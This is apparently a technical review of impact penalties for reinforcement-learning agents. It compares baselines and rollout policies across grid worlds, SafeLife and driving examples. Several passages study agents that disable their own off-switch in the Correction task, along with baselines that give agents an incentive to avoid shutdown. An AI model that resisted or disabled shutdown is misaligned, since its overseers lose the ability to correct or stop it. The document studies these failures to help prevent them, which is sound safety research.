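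The penalty is the difference between the Q-network's value for the action and its value for the no-op, so computing it requires no simulator or rollout. During the third stage, λ rises from 0.001 to 0.1 on a fixed schedule, because an agent that faced the full penalty from the start might learn to do nothing. The penalized agent's behavior affects neither the Q-network nor λ.

The pseudocode in the paper's appendix seems to contradict the main text, which says that the Q-network is fixed. The pseudocode trains the auxiliary policy and the penalized agent inside an outer loop, so the Q-network would change between rounds. But with the stated numbers of steps, this loop would run for about 24 trillion steps, whereas the experiments ran for about 5 million, so the main text must be correct.

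The continuation policy also differs slightly from the one in the AUP formula. Turner and colleagues trained the auxiliary policy with PPO, after changing its value network to estimate Q-values. PPO is an on-policy algorithm, meaning that it learns from data gathered by the policy it is training, so the Q-values estimate what the auxiliary policy achieved during training. They are used in place of the values an optimal policy would achieve. The auxiliary policy is still independent of the penalized agent's policy.

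The task may take the penalized agent to places where the auxiliary policy seldom went, and the fixed network's estimates there may be poor. In joint training, the agent's own experience would gradually correct them, but a fixed network can't improve. The extra training stages also bring each trial to about 8 GPU-hours, compared with 6 for PPO without a penalty. Turner and colleagues suggest that off-policy learning could allow the auxiliary network and the agent to train at once, though the penalty would then change during training again. They also suggest learning the difference in Q-value between an action and the no-op directly, instead of learning the two Q-values separately.

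### An explicit baseline policy

The future-task method (Krakovna et al., 2020) takes the baseline policy as an input to its algorithm. It rewards the agent for remaining able to do other tasks later. The algorithm tracks two states that are identical at the start of the episode. At each step, the agent's policy π advances the actual state, and a baseline policy π′, such as always taking the no-op, advances the reference state, which serves as the inaction baseline.

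To compute the reward at a given moment, the algorithm draws a possible future task, which is to reach some goal state. Two imaginary agents then head for the goal by the best available route, one from the actual state and one from the reference state. Whichever arrives first waits for the other, and the reward comes when both are there. If the agents need N and N′ steps, the value of the task is

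E[ γ^max(N, N′) ]

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the goal is five steps from the reference state. If the actual state is five steps away or closer, the value is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, so the agent gains nothing by making the goal easier to reach than it would have been by default. If the actual state is eight steps away, the value falls to 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43. This loss of 0.16 equals the penalty RR would give for this goal, and in a deterministic world the two methods create the same incentives.

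The agent's policy π affects the actual state, but not the reference state or the hypothetical paths to each goal. The designer supplies the policy π′ used for the reference state, and the best path to each goal depends only on the environment.

Krakovna and colleagues approximate π′ from the agent's experience. Their algorithm uses the outcomes the agent has observed after a no-op in a given state, and assumes that a no-op leaves the state unchanged if the agent hasn't tried one there. They found that this worked about as well as an exact model in their environments. But the assumption is wrong in the sushi restaurant, where the belt moves at every step. Until the agent has tried waiting, the estimated baseline contains a dish of sushi that stands still and that nobody eats. So even with an explicit baseline policy, the baseline can depend on the agent's behaviour while the agent is still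 learning what that policy does.

A version for larger worlds uses a neural network that takes a state and a goal and estimates the value of heading for that goal. The network trains on goals drawn from a store of 100 states the agent has encountered, so where the agent goes affects which goals the network learns to evaluate.

Comparing two branches is harder still in a world with chance events. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a human who walks into the room and knocks over a vase one time in ten. The agent shouldn't interfere on those occasions, and it shouldn't break the vase on the others. Averaging over both possibilities obscures this distinction, so the two branches should have the same chance events. A simulator can run both with the same random seed, but Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator.

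### Penalties that need no continuation policy

Two recent designs borrow the form of the AUP penalty but do not ask what the agent could achieve later. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, describes an assistant that can act, wait for a human's approval or switch itself off. The assistant doesn't observe the true state, so it holds a belief b, which assigns a probability to each possible state. After it acts and sees the human's reply, it has a new belief b′. The penalty for k auxiliary utilities uᵢ is

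(1/k) · Σᵢ | E_b[uᵢ(S)] − E_b′[uᵢ(S)] |

where S is the state and each utility lies between 0 and 1. One utility might be 1 if the off-switch works and 0 if it doesn't. If an action lowers the assistant's estimate that the switch works from 0.9 to 0.2, this utility contributes 0.7 to the sum.

Nayebi defines the no-op as a symbolic action that leaves the state unchanged, so the belief after a no-op is the current belief b. In the single-step game, the no-op is only a reference point, and the assistant can't choose it. Because the utilities score states directly, there is no later behaviour to specify.

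This simplicity has drawbacks outside the single-step game. If the world changes on its own, a fixed reference counts those changes as the assistant's impact, as a starting-state baseline would. The penalty can also penalize the assistant for learning. If the assistant believes the switch has a 50% chance of working and the human's reply reveals that it works, the expected utility rises from 0.5 to 1. The penalty counts this as a change of 0.5, although the switch itself has not changed.

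Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the Q-values with any scoring functions qᵢ that the designer cares to supply:

Δ(s, a) = Σᵢ | qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀) |

Here a₀ is a cautious baseline action. At each step the system chooses the candidate action with the highest U(s, a) − λ · Δ(s, a), where U is the main agent's rating of the action. The scores come from overseers, which may be smaller AI models. An overseer may consider what is likely to happen after the action, but the formula doesn't require it to.

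The baseline action is often something other than inaction. In a test on real software bugs, a coding agent wrote three patches with different amounts of effort, and a₀ was the patch that took the least effort. A smaller model scored each patch using ten calls. In text-based adventure games, which have no option to do nothing, a₀ was the action with the fewest ethical violations. It was a true no-op, staying put, only in a grid world. There, Overman and Bayati used Q-values as the scores and computed them by value iteration, which uses a model of the world and so doesn't depend on the agent's experience.

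Suppose the most thorough patch has a rating of 1 and the baseline patch 0.25, and each of the ten overseers scores the thorough patch 0.2 lower than the baseline. Then Δ is 2, and the system prefers the baseline once λ exceeds 0.375. As with AUP, the result would be the same if every overseer scored the thorough patch 0.2 higher than the baseline instead.

Overman and Bayati also tried other ways of choosing a₀ in the software test, including taking the candidate with the lowest Δ. Read literally, this rule is circular because Δ measures distance from a₀. Any candidate chosen as a₀ has a Δ of 0, so every candidate satisfies the rule. An implementation has to use some other reference point to make the choice.

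The weight λ does depend on what the system has done before. After each step it changes by η · (ℓ − α), where ℓ is the loss caused by the chosen action, α is now the loss rate the designer will tolerate, and η is a step size. In the software test η was 0.3. With a target of 5%, λ rises by 0.285 after a harmful patch and falls by 0.015 after a safe one, so it takes 19 safe patches to offset one harmful patch. However, the selection rule covers only the current step and ignores how the current choice will change λ for the next one.

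## What do the experiments show about the choice of rollout?

Most experiments on impact measures compare baselines or deviation measures and keep the continuation policy fixed. An exception is a small task from 2019 in which a robot can disable its own off-switch. Whether AUP deters the robot from doing so depends on what the robot is assumed to do after the no-op.

### The off-switch task

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five grid worlds. In each one the agent can move in four directions or do nothing, for up to 20 steps, and there is one side effect to avoid:

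- Options: pushing a crate into a corner, where it stays for good
- Damage: bumping into a person who is pacing across the room
- Correction: disabling an off-switch that would otherwise end the episode after two steps
- Offset: rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back
- Interference: stopping a pallet on its way to a person

The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching its goal or, in Offset, for rescuing the vase. In Correction it can't reach the goal without disabling the switch, so the best outcome is for it to leave the task unfinished.

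The default settings were 30 random auxiliary rewards, γ = 0.996 and λ = 0.67. Model-free AUP, a Q-learning agent, used the one-step comparison, in which the auxiliary-optimal policy takes over right after the no-op. Turner and colleagues averaged its performance over 50 trials. The other penalized agents were planners that extended the comparison with no-ops up to time step 9. The RR planner used λ = 0.2 instead.

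| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with rollouts | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Model-free AUP, no rollouts | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, counting only decreases | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
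| RR, inaction baseline | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

The results of AUP with rollouts and model-free AUP differ only in Correction. After a single no-op, the auxiliary-optimal policy can still disable the switch, so the one-step comparison does not capture the shutdown. The figures below assume a single auxiliary reward of 1 for each step the robot is on, and use Turner and colleagues' no-op value of γ/(1−γ) = 249.

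| | One-step comparison | No-op rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Value after disabling the switch | 250 | 250 |
| Value after the no-op | 249 | 0 |
| Penalty | 1 | 250 |
| Penalty after scaling, times λ | 0.003 | 0.67 |

The last row divides by Scale(s), which is 249 in both columns because its definition always uses the one-step value of the no-op.

Reaching the goal is also penalized, because it ends the episode. Every auxiliary value drops to 0 and the penalty equals Scale(s), so the agent gets 1 − λ = 0.33 for finishing its task. Ignoring discounting and the small penalties for moving, an agent that disables the switch and finishes the task gets about 0.33 under the one-step comparison and 0.33 − 0.67 = −0.34 with rollouts. An agent that does nothing gets 0, so leaving the switch alone is the better choice only with rollouts.

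The same arithmetic shows how much the result depends on λ. Under the one-step comparison, the agent gains from disabling the switch whenever 1 − λ is positive, which matches the experiment, where model-free AUP avoided disabling the switch only when λ was above 1. But at those values the agent never ends an episode by reaching the goal, even in worlds without a switch, so a heavier penalty can't replace the rollout. With rollouts, the agent gains about 1 − 2λ from disabling the switch, which is negative only when λ is above 0.5. Turner and colleagues report the rollout version's result only at λ = 0.67, so it may well fail at lower values.

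Rollouts alone were also not sufficient. The version of AUP that counts only decreases used the same no-op rollouts and still disabled the switch, because staying on increases what the robot can achieve, which this version does not count. The length of the rollout made no difference as long as it included the shutdown, the relevant event in this task.

The comparison between the two main versions isn't perfectly controlled, since one agent learns by trial and error and the other plans with a perfect model. Better learning would not have helped the first agent, though, because the one-step penalty for disabling the switch is close to zero even with exact auxiliary values.

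### Sushi, vase and box

Krakovna and colleagues tested RR with a Q-learning agent that trained for 10,000 episodes, using 20 random seeds. They tried eight penalty weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best average performance over the last 100 episodes. Performance is a score that the agent doesn't see, scaled so that 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 the unsafe behaviour.

Two of the tasks were the sushi restaurant and the rescued vase. In the third, a box blocks the agent's way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, and a slightly longer one pushes it to the side, where the agent can still move it. These are the results for RR with γᵣ = 0.99, where "good" means close to 1:

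| Task | No penalty | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise baseline with rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.8 | 0 | good | good |
| Vase | 0.98 | good | 0 | good |
| Box | 0 | good | good | good |

The AUP deviation measure gave nearly the same pattern, except that with the inaction baseline and a version that counted only decreases, the agent sometimes avoided putting the vase back. Krakovna and colleagues suspect that that version's values had not converged. The simple measure 1 − R(s; s′) scored 0 on the box task with every baseline, because both routes make the baseline state unreachable and so incur the maximum penalty.

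This is good evidence for the stepwise baseline but weak evidence about rollouts. Krakovna and colleagues always used rollouts with the stepwise baseline and never with the other two, so we can't separate the effects of the two choices using the table. The tasks probably didn't need rollouts. Options and Offset are versions of the box and vase tasks, and model-free AUP passed both without rollouts.

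Krakovna and colleagues also tried the off-switch task, but only with the starting-state and inaction baselines. With the inaction baseline, RR and AUP agents disabled the switch if the penalty counted only decreases and left it alone if the penalty counted changes in both directions, as Turner and colleagues had found. With the starting-state baseline, the agent left the switch alone under every penalty in Krakovna's experiments but disabled it in Turner's. The penalty weight may explain this difference. Krakovna and colleagues tuned theirs for each task, and Turner and colleagues report that their starting-state agent also left the switch alone once λ was above 1.

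So there is no result for stepwise RR on the one task where the continuation matters. Turner and colleagues expected RR to pass all five of their tasks if it used the stepwise baseline and counted changes in both directions. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner wrote that it would pass, without the earlier "we expect", but he reported no new run. The prediction is plausible because a no-op rollout would include the shutdown in RR's comparison, as it does in AUP's.

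### Future tasks

The future-task method of Krakovna and colleagues combines a baseline that runs from the start of the episode with the best policy for a randomly drawn goal. In their 2020 experiments, they compared it with no auxiliary reward and with a reward for being able to return to the starting state. They used the sushi and box tasks, a task with a stationary vase on the shortest path, and a puzzle in which the agent collects coins and may trap boxes against walls on the way.

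The figures below are the average number of side effects per episode or, for sushi, the number of times the agent interfered. The exact versions use 10 seeds and the neural-network versions use 50.

| Auxiliary reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not run |
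| Future tasks, with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not run |
| Future tasks, no baseline, network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, with baseline, network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method ran out of memory on the puzzle with three coins. The network could run on that puzzle, but the agent using it still caused some side effects, about a third as many as an agent with no auxiliary reward.

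Adding the baseline changed the result only in the sushi restaurant. Nothing changes in the other worlds when the agent does nothing, so the baseline state there is the starting state. Every version of the method used the same continuation, so the experiments can't show whether a different continuation would have done better or worse.

### SafeLife

The largest test of AUP used the video game SafeLife. Turner and colleagues rewarded agents for creating or removing certain patterns and measured the damage to green patterns unrelated to the task. They usually trained each type of agent on four sets of eight random levels, with up to five seeds per set. The comparison agent used the same learning algorithm, PPO, but without a penalty.

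AUP used the one-step comparison here, without an inaction rollout.

| Task | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Creating patterns, easy levels | 28% | higher than PPO's |
| Removing patterns, easy levels | about 75% | about equal |
| Creating patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Creating patterns, with cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% of PPO's |

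So the one-step comparison can prevent a good deal of damage even in a world where effects unfold over time. This is consistent with the off-switch result. The comparison detects the loss when destroying a pattern immediately lowers the value of the auxiliary reward, but it fails when the auxiliary policy can make up the difference on the next step, as it does by disabling the switch.

Very late effects have little weight in either branch. With the γ of 0.97 used in SafeLife, an auxiliary reward 100 steps away has a weight of about 0.05, and AUP's episodes in the third task lasted about 780 steps. Turner and colleagues' side-effect score does not discount late effects. It compares the green cells at the end of the episode with those that would exist if the world had evolved naturally from the start. In effect, they trained the agent with a one-step comparison but scored it against an inaction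 rollout of the whole episode.

The percentages are rough. In a second set of runs on the easy pattern-creation task, AUP with its default settings caused just over half of PPO's side effects, compared with 28% in the first set. Turner and colleagues note that the results seem sensitive to which levels the agent trains on, and they tested the agents on those same levels. AUP also learned some tasks faster than PPO, so they suspected that the penalty helped the agent learn in some way unrelated to side effects.

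SafeLife provides clear evidence against the starting-state baseline in a changing world. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) found in *SafeLife 1.0* that penalizing departures from the initial state made agents more destructive towards patterns that appeared at random, since removing them brought the world closer to how it began. When Turner and colleagues tried such a penalty on the task with random cells, the agent usually earned no reward. On two of the three tasks without random cells, the agent with this penalty caused fewer side effects than AUP but also earned less reward.

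Overman and Bayati later applied the one-step comparison to a language model agent in a text-based adventure game. It reduced the agent's rate of ethical violations from 21.5% to 10.9%, again without rollouts.

### The missing experiments

None of these studies let the agent resume its own policy in the rollout. Lindner and colleagues suggested this as future work in 2021, but a search of arXiv found no experiment with an impact penalty of this kind. None of the studies compared several continuations directly by running the same agent on the same tasks with each one.

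There is also little evidence on delayed side effects. Krakovna and colleagues used the front-door example as an argument but never tested it in an experiment. Turner and colleagues did not run SafeLife with inaction rollouts, so nobody knows how much of the remaining damage those rollouts would have prevented.

The off-switch task would be an easy place to start. If rollouts follow the robot's own policy, the no-op branch would contain a shutdown only when that policy leaves the switch alone.

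## Why might a rollout resume the agent's policy instead of assuming inaction?

A robot that stands idle does no harm in the off-switch task, but many agents can't safely stop halfway through what they are doing. Amodei, Olah and colleagues pointed this out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), before RR or AUP existed. They suggested comparing the future under the agent's current policy with the future under a passive policy, such as standing still. But they added that stopping suddenly may not be passive at all if the robot is carrying a heavy box.

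Lindner and colleagues raise the same objection to no-op rollouts. In such a rollout, an agent that jumps can't prepare to land, so the penalty for jumping includes a fall the agent would have avoided. They therefore suggest rolling out the agent's current policy instead.

### Steering on a winding road

On the winding road, no-ops can make a penalty too low or too high. The penalty for spilling coffee is too low because the coffee is lost in the baseline crash anyway. Krakovna wrote in a comment under the post *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* that inaction rollouts can also penalize the agent repeatedly for turning the wheel to stay on the road. She called this a general issue with inaction rollouts that needs fixing.

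Suppose the car leaves the road on the third no-op in a row, and the agent steers at every step. The only source of value is 1 while the coffee is in its cup and 0 once it has spilled, and γ is 0.9. With the rollout values defined earlier, the penalties for a single step are:

| Action | Both branches continue with no-ops | Both branches resume careful driving |
|---|---|---|
| Steer and keep the coffee | 0.271 − 0.19 = 0.081 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
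| Steer and spill the coffee | 0.19 − 0 = 0.19 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

The first row is for a measure that counts changes in both directions. With no-op rollouts, this measure penalises three steps of careful driving more than spilling the coffee. Once the coffee is gone, steering no longer affects the score, so the agent can minimise its penalty by spilling the coffee at once. A measure that counts only decreases wouldn't penalise the steering, but its penalty for spilling the coffee would still be only 0.19.

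Resuming the policy fixes both errors here, but only because the car survives the no-op. If a single no-op causes a crash, as in the original example, the agent cannot resume its policy, and the designer has to replace the no-op itself. Krakovna and colleagues suggested "following the road" as a better default, but noted that such a default is hard to define without reference to the task.

### The red light

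In a 2020 post under the name Vika, Krakovna gives another driving example. An agent has to drive along a straight road from A to B and gets a reward for reaching B. Once the car has accelerated, a no-op keeps it moving at a constant speed. The car is approaching a red light and a pedestrian who is crossing the road. The agent can brake and then accelerate again, or take a no-op and hit the pedestrian.

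Let the score be 1 while the pedestrian is unharmed and 0 after a collision, with γ still at 0.9. When the agent accelerates, the rollout from the moving car has a value of 0.1 because the car hits the pedestrian after one no-op. The rollout from the parked car has a value of 1, so the penalty is 0.9. The agent receives this penalty whether or not it later brakes.

At the light, the no-op is to run over the pedestrian, so doing so adds no penalty. Braking saves the pedestrian, who would have been hit in the baseline. This adds 1 to the penalty if the measure counts changes in both directions, and nothing if it counts only decreases. The total penalty is therefore 0.9 for the careless driver and either 0.9 or 1.9 for the careful one. Since the careless driver also reaches B sooner, the agent has no reason to brake.

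In the front-door example, the agent is likewise penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, and it gains nothing by closing the door behind it.

Krakovna traces both failures to a tradeoff between penalizing delayed effects and avoiding offsetting. The stepwise baseline removes every incentive to offset. That keeps the agent from putting the rescued vase back on the belt, but it also removes the reason to brake, because braking undoes an earlier action.

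Whether the agent should undo an effect depends on whether the effect is part of its task. In an example Krakovna discussed on AXRP, an agent builds a nuclear power plant that causes pollution. The designer wants the agent to clean up the pollution but not to dismantle the plant. Neither the inaction baseline nor the stepwise inaction baseline separates these two effects. Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal graph to separate them. The agent would not be allowed to offset the consequences of reaching its goal, but could offset everything else. This requires a causal graph of the world and a task with a distinct goal state.

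### Comparing the repairs

The table applies several proposed repairs to the red light. It assumes that the car reaches B one step after the collision, and it sums the penalties over the trip without discounting.

| Comparison | Agent runs the light | Agent brakes (only decreases count) | Agent brakes (both directions count) | Does the penalty depend on π? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise baseline, no-op rollouts | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.9 | No |
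| Inaction baseline from the start | 1 per step after the collision | 0 | 0 | No |
| Inaction baseline, reset at reward | 2 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Stepwise baseline, fixed default driver | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Stepwise baseline, own policy in the actual branch only | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Stepwise baseline, own policy in both branches | 0.09 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| One comparison at the start of the episode | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

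### Keeping one baseline from the start

In an inaction baseline that runs from the start of the episode, the car stays parked at A and the pedestrian stays unharmed. The measure penalizes a collision at every later step, and the agent avoids the whole penalty by braking. This doesn't require a forecast of whether the agent will brake, because the measure penalizes harm when it occurs.

After the agent reaches B and collects its reward, it may drive back, because a car at B also differs from a car parked at A. Krakovna addresses this with a state-based task reward, which the agent receives at every step it spends at B. If this reward is r per step and being at B deviates from the baseline by d, the agent stays as long as r > βd.

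Lindner and colleagues warn that a reward r high enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore side effects. Suppose running the light gets the agent to B two steps sooner. With γ at 0.9, the extra reward outweighs the penalty for the collision once r exceeds about 6β. The designer has to keep r between these limits without knowing in advance what harm the agent might do.

Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, doubted that designers could write such rewards for ambitious tasks. If an agent invents a cure for cancer, the point is everything people do with the extra years, and a task reward can't list all of that. Krakovna agreed that this was difficult and said she wasn't sure how feasible her approach was.

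The inaction baseline also depends on the state in which the agent starts. Lindner and colleagues consider an agent that takes over from a human driver while the car is moving. If the handover comes just before a red light, doing nothing would lead to a collision. The baseline then includes that collision, so the agent can run the light without penalty.

If the designer can't write a state-based reward, Krakovna suggests restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent receives a task reward. After the agent reaches B, the baseline is a car that stays at B, so the agent gains nothing by driving back. The measure also runs inaction rollouts when it resets and when the episode ends, to detect harm that hasn't happened yet. At the red light, the measure penalizes the agent for the collision until the agent reaches its destination, and gives no penalty if the agent brakes.

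Restarting the baseline at each reward works only if rewards are rare and mark real progress. Designers often add small rewards along the way to help an agent learn. If the agent got a reward for setting off, the baseline would restart with the car already moving, and the collision would again be the default. Krakovna told AXRP that resetting the baseline felt "a bit hacky" and that she had no good answer to what the right baseline is.

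A commenter on her post, adamShimi, proposed comparing the current state with the outcome of each action, braking or running the light. Hitting the pedestrian is a bigger change than stopping the car, so the agent would brake. Turner liked this baseline but said it gives the agent a strong incentive to avoid shutdown. An agent that is running now and could stay on would receive a large penalty for letting its designers switch it off.

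### Replacing inaction with a default driver

In the same discussion, Turner suggested training a "dumber" policy to serve as the inaction policy at each step. The impact measure would then compare the agent with a simple driver who does what drivers normally do. If that driver stops at red lights, the agent receives a penalty of 1 for running the light and none for braking. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues suggested a similar approach of starting from a policy that is known to be safe but performs poorly, and improving on it.

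The penalty does not depend on π as long as the designer trains the default driver separately and then keeps it fixed. If the designer kept updating the driver to match the agent's latest behaviour, the penalty would depend on π again.

Using driving as the default instead of standing still also changes what the baseline means. Krakovna and colleagues want the baseline to filter out events that the agent didn't cause, and standing still does that without any judgement about good driving. A default policy that stops at red lights includes such a judgement. With a driving default, the impact measure may also penalize an agent for doing nothing.

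The designer also needs a way to obtain this policy. Lindner and colleagues note that experts could write one, but that this takes time and isn't always possible. A human could also provide the default. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes a 2021 proposal by Kosoy whose reference is an agent that always hands the decision to a human, although the proposal uses this comparison to judge performance, not impact.

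Training a model to imitate a safe driver has its own weakness. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) studies agents penalized for straying from a base policy, as measured by the KL divergence, which is large when the agent often does things the base policy rarely does. If the base policy is a Bayesian model that predicts what a trusted policy would do, staying close to the model doesn't guarantee staying close to the trusted policy. The model has to give some probability to actions the trusted policy would never take, because its limited data can't rule them out.

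For example, the model might assign a 1% chance to running the light at an unfamiliar junction. An agent that always runs it would have a KL penalty of ln 100, or about 4.6. The penalty would be infinite if measured against a real driver who never runs it. An impact measure compares states instead of action probabilities, but a learned default driver could make the same mistake. If it ran the light at that junction, any resulting collision would be part of the baseline.

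Whoever chooses the default can manipulate it. In Chen's proposed insurance scheme, the contract fixes the safe default for each action in advance, so an operator can't choose a default afterward to minimize the charge.

### Resuming the agent's own policy

The remaining rows of the table use the agent's own policy, π. Suppose the measure follows π in the actual branch and no-ops in the baseline branch, as Lindner and colleagues propose. When the agent accelerates, the rollout now includes whatever it will do at the light. The penalty for accelerating is zero if the agent will brake and 0.9 if it won't. If the measure counts only decreases, the agent now has a reason to brake, because the penalty for accelerating depends on what π does later.

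Using the agent's policy in both branches penalizes the collision much less. For an agent that runs red lights, the baseline branch is a one-step pause followed by the same collision. If the pedestrian is still crossing, the penalty is 0.19 − 0.1 = 0.09. A designer therefore has to choose between two flaws. If both branches continue the same way, there is no penalty for pausing, but the penalty for the collision almost disappears. Different continuations penalize the collision by the right amount but may also penalize a harmless pause, as in the earlier example with the robot and the button.

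Neither version helps if the measure counts changes in both directions. If the agent does nothing at the light, it hits the pedestrian before any policy can resume, so it still receives a penalty of 1 for braking.

No-op rollouts also have the advantage of accounting for the possibility that somebody may need to switch the agent off partway through its plan. If the agent were switched off on the way to the light, the car would keep going, so a penalty of 0.9 for accelerating would be justified. An own-policy rollout is otherwise a better forecast, but it misses this risk because it assumes that the agent will still be there to brake.

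Krakovna's single penalty avoids the pause by comparing, at the start of the episode, a rollout of the agent's policy with an inaction rollout. If the agent will run the light, its rollout value is 0.19 and the parked car's is 1, so the penalty is 0.81. If the agent will brake, the penalty is 0, whichever directions of change the measure counts.

A commenter called Flo objected that this penalty depends on the whole policy, and couldn't see how it would make standard reinforcement learning easier to apply. Standard algorithms are designed for a reward at each step that depends only on that step. Here the penalty at A changes when the agent changes its plan for the light. Krakovna replied that the measure can sample a random number of steps, but sampling doesn't remove the dependence on the policy.

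Sampling also makes the penalty noisier. If the number of steps equals k with probability (1−γ)γᵏ, the average penalty is the same 0.81, but in any one episode an agent that runs the light receives a penalty of 0 with probability 0.19 and 1 with probability 0.81.

Even with sampling, a measure that follows the agent's policy needs a complete model of the environment, because it has to predict the result of every action the agent might take, such as how far the car slides when it brakes on a wet road. An inaction rollout only requires predicting what a no-op does in each state. For designers without a complete model, Krakovna recommends drawing one baseline state at random from an inaction rollout that begins at the start of the episode. This works at the red light, where the parked car looks the same at every moment. In the sushi restaurant, the sample might come from before the human has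 eaten, and the agent would again have a reason to interfere.

In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) consider a compromise in which the agent chooses a whole policy for the next τ steps and the measure compares the policy's results with those of τ steps of inaction. The agent can offset its own actions within that window, so it gets credit for braking as long as the window extends past the light. If the window ends before the collision, the measure doesn't count the collision. Naiff and Goel argue that some short-term offsetting is desirable, as with the door, and that even the undesirable kind may not do much harm. Undoing old changes is more dangerous, because people may have made decisions that rely on them.

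## If the rollout resumes the agent's own policy, is there a consistent answer?

When both branches resume the agent's own policy, the agent needs to know the penalties to find its best policy, but it needs to know its policy to compute the penalties. One approach is to pick a policy, compute the penalties from it and find the best policy under those penalties. If that is the policy originally picked, the answer is consistent.

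### Self-consistent policies

As before, Vᵢ^π(s) is the amount of auxiliary reward i that the agent collects from state s onward by following π. If both branches resume π after the compared step, the penalty for action a in state s is

D_π(s, a) = Σᵢ | E[ Vᵢ^π(state after a) ] − E[ Vᵢ^π(state after ∅) ] |

If we hold the π inside D_π fixed, the agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process with reward R − λ·D_π. The policy π is self-consistent if it is optimal in that process from every state, including states that π never reaches. The auxiliary values here don't include the penalty, because including it would raise a separate problem.

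Philosophers had a similar idea long before impact measures. Richard Jeffrey advised choosing the act that best suits "the person you expect to be when you will have chosen", and called such an act ratifiable (quoted in Halpern, 2018, *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*). An agent that has settled on a self-consistent policy is in this position, because its own decision gives it no reason to change its mind.

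### A vase with three answers

A robot stands next to a vase. At each step it can break the vase, for a one-time reward of 5, or do nothing (a no-op). The only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the vase is intact. Let γ be 0.9 and λ be 1, and suppose the robot's policy is to break an intact vase with probability p at each step.

If the robot breaks the vase now, the actual branch collects no more auxiliary reward. In the baseline branch the robot pauses, the vase is intact for at least one more step, and then the robot resumes its policy. The value W of that branch satisfies W = 1 + 0.9 · (1−p) · W, so the penalty for breaking the vase is

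W(p) = 1 / (1 − 0.9 · (1−p))

Leaving the vase alone has no penalty, because both branches are then the same. If the reward for breaking the vase exceeds the penalty, the robot should break it immediately, since waiting only discounts the gain.

| Planned chance of breaking per step (p) | Penalty for breaking now | Reward minus penalty | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −5 | never break |
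| 0.05 | 6.9 | −1.9 | never break |
| 1/9 | 5 | 0 | anything |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 1.4 | break at once |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | break at once |

Three policies are self-consistent: never break the vase, always break it, and break it with probability 1/9. As in the earlier vase example, a robot that always breaks vases is penalized only for the one extra step the vase would have lasted if the robot had paused. If a robot that never breaks vases did break one, it would be penalized for the loss of the vase's whole future.

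No-op rollouts and the auxiliary-optimal continuation both give a penalty of 10 whatever the robot plans, so the robot leaves the vase alone.

A designer could try to remove the bad answer by raising λ. With no-op rollouts, the agent protects the vase once λ exceeds 0.5. With own-policy rollouts, never breaking the vase also becomes self-consistent at that point, but always breaking it remains self-consistent until λ reaches 5. The designer therefore needs ten times the weight to be sure of protecting the vase, and a weight that large would also discourage useful actions. The factor is 1/(1−γ), so it would be 250 with the γ of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used.

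### Does a self-consistent policy always exist?

The vase world has more than one consistent answer, but another world might have none. Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* mentions own-policy rollouts but does not address whether a self-consistent policy exists. A theorem about a wider class of problems settles this for finite worlds with discounting.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study worlds in which rewards and transitions can depend directly on the agent's policy as well as on its actions. In one of their examples, other drivers cut in front of a self-driving car more often if they know that it always drives carefully, but not if it merely happens to be careful that day. They prove that if the rewards and transition probabilities vary continuously with the policy, at least one policy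 uses only actions that are optimal given that policy. They do not discuss impact penalties, but R − λ·D_π is a reward of this kind, and a policy that uses only such optimal actions in every state is self-consistent.

Applied to the penalty, the argument runs as follows.

1. A randomized policy assigns probabilities to the actions in each state. Averaging two such policies state by state gives another policy, so the set of policies is convex. It is also closed and bounded.
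2. A small change in π causes only a small change in D_π. The values Vᵢ^π solve a set of linear equations whose coefficients vary continuously with π. Because γ is below 1, these equations always have exactly one solution, which also varies continuously. Taking absolute values doesn't introduce any jumps.
3. For a fixed π, the policies that are optimal from every state are exactly those that use only the best actions in each state. Averaging two of them gives another policy that uses only best actions, so the set of best responses is convex too. It is never empty, because every finite process with discounting has an optimal policy.
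4. If a sequence of policies approaches π, and a sequence of best responses to them approaches some policy σ, then σ is a best response to π. This holds because the optimal values change continuously with the reward.

Under these conditions, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some policy is a best response to itself. *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria* (2026) uses the same theorem for a different loop, in which an agent's policy determines which model of the world best fits its experience, and that model determines the agent's policy.

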